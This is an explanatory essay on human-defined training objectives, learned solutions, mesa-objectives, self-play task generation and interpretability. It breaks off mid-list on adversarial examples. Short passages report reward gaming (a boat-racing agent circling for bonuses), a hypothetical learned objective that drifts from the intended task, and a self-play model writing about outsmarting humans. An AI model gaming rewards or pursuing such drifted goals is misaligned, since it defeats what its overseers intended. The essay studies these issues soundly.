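# Must neural networks be trained on human-defined problems, and could they learn objectives that humans cannot interpret?

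## Problem, training objective, learned solution and learned objective

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from data. People choose the task, collect examples, and run a procedure that adjusts a very large number of values inside the program until its answers score well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks "aren't built; they're grown." Networks made this way play Go and poker better than any human and predict how proteins fold, and nobody knows how to write a program by hand that does the same.

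People usually supply the problem, but no one writes down what the network learns from training. This raises the questions of whether people have to supply the problem at all, and whether a network could come to pursue something that people can't understand. Both questions quickly become confusing because ordinary talk about what a network is "for" doesn't distinguish between the problem someone wants solved, the formula that stands in for it during training, the method the network ends up using, and a goal the network may have of its own.

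### How a network learns

Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), a philosophical defence of neural networks against their critics, describes a network as layers of simple nodes that pass activation to one another along weighted links. A photograph enters as a list of brightness values. Each node in the next layer multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its links, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. "Deep" networks have from five to hundreds of layers. The last layer produces an answer, such as a probability of 0.8 that a patient is ill. The weights determine what the network does, and they are typically random before training.

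To improve the answers, the trainers need a number that measures how bad they are, called the loss. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the patient is ill, an answer of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The trainers average the loss over many examples.

Gradient descent then reduces the average loss. For each weight, it uses calculus to find a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It moves every weight a small step against its slope (new weight = old weight − step size × slope) and repeats this, often many thousands of times. The weights change only in response to the loss and the examples, whatever the trainers had in mind when they chose the task.

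Some tasks have no correct answer for each case. A network that plays a game gets a reward instead, a number that programmers design to go up when play goes well, and training changes the weights so as to collect more of it. Reward and problem can come apart. Buckner retells a case from the company OpenAI, whose network learned to play a boat-racing game by steering in tight circles and collecting bonus items that kept reappearing. The score kept climbing and the boat never finished the race. (Critics take this as a mark against such networks; Buckner replies that humans do the same sort of thing all the time.)

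As the network turns an input into an answer, its nodes take on patterns of activity. Some of these patterns are representations, meaning that they track something and the network uses them in its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three tests for whether a pattern represents a property, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, so that a separate small program can read the property off it. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent. If they copy the pattern from a picture that has the property into a run on a picture that lacks it, the network should tend to treat the second picture as if it had the property.

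A feature is a single distinction that a network encodes, such as "there is a vertical edge here". Researchers often model it as a direction. If the activations in a layer are the coordinates of a point, moving the point along that direction means more of the property, and moving it the opposite way means less. The word's meaning varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of it for single nodes, directions and parts of larger circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle, which is the pattern inside the network, from the content, which is the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers can now build very large dictionaries of candidate features, but these are not yet a reliable inventory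 of the features in a trained network.

### An invented example

Doctors want to know which patients have a certain skin disease. This is the problem, and it would exist without computers. They collect photographs of 1,000 patients, one each. Of the 500 patients from a specialist clinic, 450 have the disease, and of the 500 from a general hospital, 50 do. The clinic's camera prints a small mark in the corner of each picture.

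The training objective is the average cross-entropy on these 1,000 labelled photographs. It stands in for the problem but differs from it, because the photographs cover only patients at two hospitals.

Suppose the network has a single weight *w*, and its input *m* is +1 for a marked photograph and −1 for an unmarked one. The predicted probability of illness is 1/(1 + e^(−*wm*)). Gradient descent starts at *w* = 0, where every patient gets 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss is the average of (prediction − truth) × *m*. This is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for marked photographs and (0.5 − 0.1) × (−1) = −0.4 for unmarked ones, so the overall slope is −0.4. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.553. Further steps bring *w* to about 2.2, where marked photographs get 0.9, unmarked ones get 0.1, and the loss stops falling at 0.325.

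Suppose that a rule based on the skin alone would be right for 85% of the patients. If it gave each answer 85% confidence, its loss would be 0.423. This is higher than the loss from using the mark, and training uses only the loss to compare them. A larger network would probably use both clues, but training would push it towards the mark from the first step. "Marked means ill" is the learned solution, or a big part of it. At a third hospital, whose camera prints no mark, the one-weight network gives every patient a 10% chance of being ill.

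This network almost certainly has no goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on a criterion represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without any such search, so it is not an optimiser, and the paper treats image classifiers, in general, as non-optimisers too.

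For the example to include a learned objective, the machine must be able to act. Suppose the network controls a movable camera and receives a reward of 1 for each correct diagnosis. It might learn to simulate possible camera movements and choose the one that brings the mark most clearly into view. Its learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective, would then be to get the mark in the frame. In the third hospital, it might keep searching skilfully for the mark and leave the patient's skin unexamined. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in those mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue.

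### Real hospitals

The photographs are an invented example, but *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in networks trained on real chest radiographs with cross-entropy and gradient descent. The images came from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the radiographs were labelled as pneumonia, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 1.2%, and a hospital network in Indiana, with 1.0%. Each network's score was the chance that it ranked a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that used only the hospital's name scored 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test.

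That drop could have other causes, since hospitals differ in their patients and in how they label images. An experiment by Zech and colleagues is better evidence, because it changed only how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. When the pneumonia rate was 5% in both training hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana data held only 39 pneumonia cases, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but a fall is what one would expect if the network were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

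A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and heatmaps of its activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network used this token, although the result is often retold that way. They also found that the hospital-naming network usually didn't need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The identifying feature may be a faint difference in image processing spread over the whole image. Heatmaps are of limited help in finding such a feature. In experiments that masked parts of medical images, *Mask of Truth* found that a network may attend to the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

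Newer and much larger networks have the same problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten general-purpose networks for tissue images, which others adapt to particular diagnoses. The medical centre was easier to predict from their representations than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of twenty such networks, which found none fully robust to differences between centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) retrained ten networks to address the problem.

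The data reward the shortcut in all these cases, but better data might not be enough to determine what a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The networks did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe how they worked. The same problem and training objective had led to different learned solutions.

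### Who defines what

A person may define any one of the four without defining the others. The doctors' problem is human-defined whether the engineers write the training objective themselves or take the reward from a second trained model, although in the second case no one has written down the measure of success. Conversely, a programmer can write an explicit loss for predicting the output of a random process that nobody cares about.

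The method can also come from people or from training. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used procedures its programmers supplied, while later game-playing networks learned their own. Designers can also deliberately build a goal-directed search into a system. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing agent with planning built into its design, and argue that training could in principle produce a similar search without anyone intending it.

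Their example of how much these can differ is evolution, though they warn that the analogy does not hold up under close examination. Roughly speaking, natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. It produced human brains, but people pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. Still, no person set up this selection process, and the resulting goals differ from what it selected for.

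### The two questions

A learned solution or objective is human-interpretable if people can state it, in concepts they have or could learn, well enough to predict what the network will do. It may be hard to interpret because its description is too long. A printout of the pneumonia network's 6,963,081 parameters, for example, would be a complete description, but no one could use it. It may also rest on a concept that people would first have to learn, or on something for which there is no human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these last cases "alien concepts", but don't claim to know how many there are. Researchers who try to interpret networks mostly assume that a readable description exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this a belief and notes that the field has no shared formal definition of the kind of description it seeks.

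These terms let us state the title's two questions precisely. The first is whether training a network requires a person to have stated what the network should solve, before and apart from any loss or reward. The second is whether a trained network could represent a goal, and select its actions by it, when no one can state that goal in human-interpretable terms. The second question is narrower than whether networks are hard to understand, because a network's learned solution can be hard to understand even if the network has no goal. Evidence about solutions that are hard to understand is still relevant, because a learned objective, if there is one, is part of the learned solution.

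An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. "Marked means ill" is a readable solution to a human problem. For an unreadable one, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites a demonstration that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, even where human experts cannot perceive the signal. People chose the target and its categories, and that did not give them a method they could follow. (Someone may yet find words for the signal. Imperceptible is not the same as inexpressible.)

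Conversely, a problem that no human defined can have a solution that humans easily understand. For example, a program that invents tasks at random might produce the task of answering "yes" whenever the third digit of a string is odd. Nobody had that problem in mind, but its solution is easy to state. A person did write the program, but nobody wrote evolution, which produced plant shoots that follow a simple rule: bend towards the light. Evolution also produced the human brain, which nobody can yet describe well enough to predict what a person will do next.

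## Whether a person has to define the problem

In principle, a person doesn't have to define the problem, because gradient descent makes no use of anyone's reasons for choosing a loss or a reward. In practice, people nearly always specify something in advance, and researchers who tried to specify less have run into trouble. How much people specify varies a lot between training methods.

### From labelled data to self-made tasks

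People specify the most about a problem when they label data. In the hypothetical skin example, the doctors supplied the question, the permitted answers and the right answer for each photograph.

People define less of the problem for language models, the networks behind chatbots. Engineers split a very large collection of writing into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is also cross-entropy. Nobody assigns the network translation or arithmetic problems, but it improves at both because the writing contains examples of them. People wrote nearly all of this text, but they wrote it for other people and for their own purposes.

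DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any examples of human games. People supplied the rules and the aim of winning, so its problem was defined very precisely. A language model is trained on a huge amount of human material, but its problem stays vague. This makes it hard to place the two on a single scale of human involvement.

Some researchers remove the aim too. With a curiosity reward, the network predicts what it will observe next, and the reward is the size of its error. With a novelty reward, a network scores well if it behaves differently from earlier networks. Neither reward specifies a task, but someone still has to decide how to measure error or difference, and the obvious measures can fail. Random static on a screen is never predictable, so a network rewarded only for prediction error can collect reward forever by facing the screen.

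In open-ended learning, new tasks keep appearing during training and nobody fixes a final target. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to PowerPlay, a 2013 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the pair only if the changed solver can do the new task and all the old ones. POET (2019) evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that have to cross them. DeepMind's XLand (2021) generates games in three-dimensional worlds and trains its agents on the ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for them.

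People chose the handful of numbers that describe a POET course and the list of relations, such as one object being near another, from which XLand composes its goals. A POET walker may meet a wider gap than anyone had in mind, but it will never meet an obstacle that those numbers can't describe, such as a locked door. A programming language is much less restrictive, so language models, which can write programs, look promising for inventing tasks.

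### Absolute Zero

The usual way to improve a language model's reasoning is to collect thousands of questions with known answers and reward the model when a verifier marks its answer correct. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected no such questions. In their system a single language model both proposes tasks and solves them, and a code executor (a program that runs Python code) checks its work in both roles.

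Every task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. In a deduction task, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. In an induction task, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. One round of training goes like this:

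1. The model reads a few tasks it wrote earlier, along with an instruction to produce something different, and writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses certain barred packages or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise the result becomes the official answer, which nobody had to know beforehand.
3. The model tries to solve the task, and Python marks the attempt. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1.
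4. The model also earns a reward for having proposed the task, and training adjusts its weights to increase both rewards.

(For induction tasks, the system takes a program from its store, and the model writes new inputs and the description.)

The reward for proposing a task depends on how often the model can solve it. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is 1 − *s*, which is 0 when every attempt succeeds. The reward is also 0 when every attempt fails. A task that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves in 4 of 8 gets 0.5.

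The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model solves at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while a task solved in none earns nothing. A task can therefore earn a high reward through luck. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess which of eight numbers comes out. In eight attempts, the model will guess correctly at least once about two-thirds of the time. When it does, the task will usually earn a high reward even though the model has worked nothing out.

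The process started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that even this was unnecessary. Their best result at the main model size came from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with about seven billion weights that had already been trained on a great deal of code. Its average over coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it practised only on coding tasks. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples, averaged 48.6 over the coding and mathematics tests.

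That comparison mixes two starting points, because the earlier model started from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the plain version, less than the earlier model. From the coding version, the models trained on human questions reached at most 44.3, well below Absolute Zero's 50.4. Whether self-made tasks or human questions worked better therefore depended on the starting model. On Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to a different model family, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points and training on curated mathematics questions added 4.5.

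Most of the improvement came from practice on tasks that the model could already write when prompted, without being trained to propose them. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the plain Qwen model, which scored 39.8 before training. It reached 45.4 when they trained only its solving, and 46.8 when they trained its proposing as well.

The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no curated questions and answers. People had still written most of the text and code that the model had already learned from, and Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three types of task, the prompts and the reward formula. They also report that the Llama version once wrote about wanting to outsmart "less intelligent humans". One sentence is poor evidence of a goal, but they took it as a reason for people to keep supervising such systems.

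### What models propose when left alone

In the systems built since Absolute Zero, the tasks that models write for themselves have mostly stayed too close to what a person would ask, though in principle they could be very different.

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) tested Absolute Zero on models that had already received extensive training after next-token prediction. It also tested R-Zero, a similar method that takes the model's most common answer as correct instead of running code. On two Llama models, Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score by only 1.1 and 0.9 points. On two models trained heavily in reasoning, the two methods lowered mathematics scores in three of four cases. Kwan and colleagues attribute the poor results to the proposer, which kept returning to familiar kinds of problem and so gave the solver nothing new to learn.

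Their remedy is an extra reward for a problem that differs from all earlier ones. A separate network turns each problem into a list of numbers, and the reward grows with the distance to the nearest earlier problem. Starting from "What is 1+1?", this system improved the two Llama models by 4.0 and 3.3 points, more than training on over 7,000 human-annotated examples did. The diversity reward nearly doubled the range of mathematical concepts in the problems. But the distances came from a network that other people had trained.

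*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the narrowing. A model that draws tasks from its own most probable outputs, without outside correction, tends to produce clean, familiar tasks like those in its original training text and to neglect rarer material such as subtle metaphors and logical paradoxes. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes the same narrowing in models told only to write diverse tasks. To prevent it, *Tool-R0* has the user specify a mix of subjects and formats, which the system then samples from.

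Models can also drift towards nonsense, because a proposer rewarded for defeating the solver may score well with a meaningless string of characters. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) guards against this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original version, which was trained on human text.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) reports that self-made tasks worked nearly as well as human-annotated ones in one test environment. But many newer methods bring back human material. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few uses labelled examples to guide the proposer, and SPICE generates questions from existing documents.

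SPADE, by Liu and colleagues, goes further than Absolute Zero in one respect, because the model also writes the verifier. It writes a complete small world as a program, including the rules for what happens after each action and the code that gives the reward, along with a hint. The model then plays with and without the hint, and its reward for designing the world is the difference between the two average scores. If the hint raises the average score from 0.2 to 0.9, the reward for the design is 0.7. The model gets no reward for designing an impossible world, where it scores 0 with or without the hint, or a trivial one, where it always scores 1.

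On eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning, the largest SPADE model scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best competing model trained in fixed environments. But Liu and colleagues found it critical to provide the designer with documents from a large collection of training text. They argue that without such material, a model can't set itself challenges beyond its existing knowledge.

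In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected a coding assistant to a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They told it to begin and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped, without asking it to come up with tasks. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each. One spelled its name in cubes, rolled the rock at ten cubes arranged like bowling pins, and laid out Orion and the Big Dipper on the ground.

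Nobody had assigned any of this, although the starting files described the agent as curious and easily bored. Its weights didn't change during the run, and it learned only through notes it saved. Some copies found a technique that the island's designers hadn't known was possible, but what the agents chose to do was often very human, presumably because the language model had learned about bowling and constellations from people.

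### The regress argument

In all of these systems, someone who looks for the human contribution finds one. Sceptics can turn this into a general argument:

1. Training changes a network only in response to some signal, such as a loss, a reward or a rule about which networks survive.
2. If no person chose the tasks, something else generates them, and some standard settles which tasks to keep and which answers count as right.
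3. Either a person chose that standard or another process produced it. If another process produced it, the same is true of the standard behind that process.
4. In a machine that people built, this can't go on for ever. It stops at a verifier, an environment or a measure of interest that a person chose.
5. So every trained network is working on a problem that a person defined.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and recent work illustrates the third. Absolute Zero left the tasks to the model and kept Python as the verifier. SPADE left the verifier to the model as well, but people still set the rule about hints. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) handles tasks that have no checkable answer by training the judge during self-play. The system improves for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods get worse after two.

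The J-Zero judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the model produced it. For example, an answer built from solutions to smaller parts should be better than one produced all at once. Chu and colleagues chose that rule, and their judge began as a ready-made scoring network. As expected from the argument, the human choice again moved up a level, this time to the rule for which answer should be better.

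The argument goes wrong in the step from premise 4 to the conclusion, because choosing a standard is much less than defining a problem. One task Absolute Zero wrote for itself involved finding a run of numbers in a list that adds up to a given total. Zhao and colleagues chose Python as the verifier, but they could have done so without stating that problem or ever thinking of it.

A defender of the argument can reply that people still defined the overall problem, because Zhao and colleagues wanted a model that reasons better and said so before they trained anything. That is true, and people probably had a goal in mind for almost every network they have trained. But the goal only explains why the project exists. If someone had started the same program by accident, the weights would have changed in the same way.

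The premises do support the claim that people influence what a built system learns, to varying degrees. In POET, the people who choose the numbers that describe a course determine most of what its walkers will ever face. Choosing Python as the language for tasks determines very little, and the content of the tasks then comes largely from the human text the model was trained on.

Biological evolution is a good test of the argument because nobody chose what counted as success. That depended on the climate, the chemistry of the surroundings and the other organisms, which the same process had produced. If we follow premise 3 upwards, we reach physics without finding a person. Yet evolution produced brains, which are networks that learn. So learning in general doesn't need anyone to define a problem, and premise 4 is true only because it is limited to machines that people built.

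The defender can't say that evolution isn't training because it has no loss function, since the first premise had to include rules about survival to cover systems like POET.

A better, practical reply is that engineers lack the enormous world and billions of years that evolution had, and so far they have compensated for much of the difference with human-made material. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, count natural evolution as an open-ended process and observe that its computational counterparts largely are not.

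*Problem Learning* (Zhang, 2021) proposes that machines should learn to define problems themselves. It defines a problem as a set of questions, a set of possible answers, and a metric that scores any way of matching them. In a variant, the answers are also unknown, and finding them is part of the problem. A machine could then search for new combinations of these parts. Suppose it knows one problem that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and another that sorts sentences into six emotions. It could keep the photographs and pair each animal with each emotion, which gives eighteen labels such as "happy cat" and "angry dog".

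Zhang calls this a path towards the free will of machines, but requires every learned problem to be "valid and ethical". A valid problem is solvable and acceptable in its society, and the ethical requirement might exclude, for instance, predicting someone's sexual orientation. These requirements are a human standard, as the regress argument predicts. But they only rule some problems out, so aXsystem that follows them still has to find a problem to learn.

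Zhang's own example shows that the requirement might exclude good problems. Predicting the motion of the planets was once unacceptable on religious grounds, so a machine that applied the social test at the time would have rejected one of the best problems in the history of science, though Zhang allows that a far-sighted machine might raise problems before their time. Without the requirement, the search would still run, but it would find a great many problems that nobody has any reason to care about.

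A network can therefore learn without a person defining the problem. People's choices make it more likely that what the network learns is valuable to them, and so far have also helped keep self-generated tasks from becoming repetitive.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Setting a target may affect what a network learns internally, even if no one has to set one. The clearest evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs.

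Each picture came from its own small network, which took each point's two coordinates and distance from the centre and returned a colour for that point. A visitor saw fifteen pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced a new batch by randomly altering the parents' networks. Visitors could publish their results and continue from one another's. Nobody set a target, so a visitor whose egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead.

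One line of pictures led to a skull, and in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to draw it. They rearranged the bred network into regular layers without changing what it computes, then gave a copy of that layout fresh random weights. They trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's colours, and its picture looks identical to the original.

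Since the only input is a position, any node's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patchwork.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the other network, every such change spoiled the picture in a meaningless way. They found the same contrast when they changed many weights together in random directions, so it didn't depend on looking at individual nodes or weights. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two networks that draw a butterfly.

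Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the shared shape of the two halves of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately change together. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each idea is represented once and can change without affecting the others. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured representations, including in large models.

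If so, the bred network would be easier for humans to interpret because it had no target. But the two networks differ in other ways that could explain the result.

One difference is the search method. Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and adds nodes and links over the generations. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first and something like a face came next, so the skull inherited both. Gradient descent started with the full layout and was aimed directly at the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley that helps to separate the effect of the method from that of the target. They used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the results had more nodes and links than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target causes some of the fracture, although a larger network isn't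 necessarily a fractured one.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the layout instead. The researchers kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained it by gradient descent on the fixed picture. Many of the patterns inside the network were symmetric, though the effect was fragile. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed nodes that behaved like other nodes in the same layer, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. This also made the patterns inside more orderly. Other ways of cutting a network to the same size didn't have this effect, and the number of layers had to be about right for each picture.

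For their main measure, Do and colleagues slightly changed each weight and asked a vision-language model (a network that takes both pictures and text) whether the result was still a skull. This is a rough test of order, since a weight that did nothing would also pass. Still, a fixed target evidently doesn't always produce a fractured interior, and wiring accounts for some of the difference between the two skulls.

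The domain is also a toy one, because each network draws only a single picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that had to draw thousands of skulls might learn symmetry once and reuse it. For evidence from larger models, they point to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got a similar sum with chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-3 has separate machinery for the same arithmetic, but it might also have one unreliable method that happened to fail on the second sum. The later GPT-4 doesn't make the mistake, though they acknowledge that its correct answers don't show whether its internal workings are any better organized.

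The most important confound here is that a person made a choice at every generation in Picbreeder. Although it had no target, the bred skull in a sense involved more human judgement than the trained one. Visitors saw only pictures, but their choices could also shape the interior of a network. They would abandon a network if most small changes ruined its picture, and would be more likely to find offspring they liked if small changes widened a mouth or tilted a head. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives much the same explanation, that Picbreeder favoured networks whose variations people find compelling. The weights may correspond to human ideas because people spent years selecting for pictures that varied in ways they cared about.

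Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human visitors. They judge the human collection more evocative and diverse. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car, while the models reached a car by smaller steps, through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The models also tended to publish quickly and stop, so Earle and colleagues had to make them continue for twenty generations. Random choices added some variety, but a lot of them lowered the quality of the pictures.

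They measured the pictures and their ancestry, and weren't trying to reproduce the tidy interiors. Looking inside the networks that the models bred would help to separate the effect of having no target from the effect of the human visitors' choices, though only partly, because the models learned what pictures look like from human pictures and captions. If those networks were fractured inside, that would suggest that the skull network's tidy interior owed more to its human breeders than to the lack of a target.

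## What makes a learned solution human-interpretable

People can understand the inside of the bred skull network because some of its nodes draw a recognisable mouth or nose. Few learned solutions divide so clearly into recognisable parts. Some methods that look alien still count as human-interpretable, because people can describe them well enough to predict what the network will do. Others fail that test for different reasons, only some of which could be permanent.

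### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 is 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums without giving it a method, and it learned to do the others too. They worked out from its weights and activity that it turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and finds which number lies at the resulting angle.

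The network stores each number as a point on a circle, whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum of two angles, A and B:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The cosine of 7's angle is −0.866 and its sine is −0.5. For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.866. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with that cosine and sine is 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock.

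The network then scores each candidate answer, at angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1. Its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably, so the network uses five circles with different steps between one number and the next. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. On a circle with steps 52 times as long, for example, neighbouring numbers lie about 166 degrees apart, so the right answer's neighbours score −0.97.

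Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's activity. The network did much worse when they deleted the parts that belong to the circles, and at least as well as before when they deleted the rest.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that use the circle differently, by taking the point halfway between the two numbers. For 7 and 8, that point lies in the direction of 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its halfway point on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza.

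The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 0 and 6, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. A pizza network should therefore have lower confidence on such sums, although its other circles help, while a clock network should have about the same confidence on all sums. Because both methods give the right answers, Zhong and colleagues used this difference in confidence to tell them apart. To identify which method a network uses, an explanation therefore has to predict more than the network's final answers.

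It took longer to explain how the nodes in the network's middle layer turn points on a circle into a sum, because they can't multiply two numbers directly. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that in pizza networks these nodes together approximate the area under a curve, much as a student might by adding up the areas of thin strips. Nobody teaches children to add like this, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method and use it to predict what the network will do.

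### Perfect chess without a plan

An endgame table covers every chess position with a given small number of pieces and records the result of perfect play and the number of moves to checkmate. A program builds the table backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position from which the attacker can move to a marked position, then every position in which all the defender's moves lead to a marked position. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark.

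The chess endgame table involves no neural network or training, and nothing about it is secret. Its goal is checkmate, and every winning move it gives is provably one of the fastest. In 2012, researchers in Moscow used the Lomonosov supercomputer to compute the tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, which fill about 140 terabytes. The longest win in them takes 549 moves, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight.

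Experts find no plan in the table's longest wins. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, said that a grandmaster would play an earlier one, 262 moves long, no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. The objective is still checkmate, so moves can be baffling even when everyone knows exactly what they are for.

The tables also show that the definition of human-interpretable needs a limit on effort. People must be able to use a statement to predict the system without, in effect, running it. "It plays the move that leads to mate soonest" uses only human concepts and predicts every move exactly, but getting a prediction from it requires repeating the whole computation. If that statement counted as human-interpretable, a printout of a network's weights would too.

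Shorter endings sometimes meet this stricter standard. The grandmaster John Nunn studied the tables for endings with five pieces and turned some of them into advice that players can follow. Nobody knows whether the 549-move win has a similar summary. It might be just a long consequence of how the pieces move, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. In that case, the table wouldn't contain any concept that people lack.

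### Patterns that people can't see

A small change to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network give a confident wrong answer. In the best-known example, a network labels a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first blamed this on quirks that networks had picked up from random noise in their training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation, that the change adds a pattern that really does help to predict the label. Their experiment went as follows:

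1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships.
2. For each training photograph they picked a class at random and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
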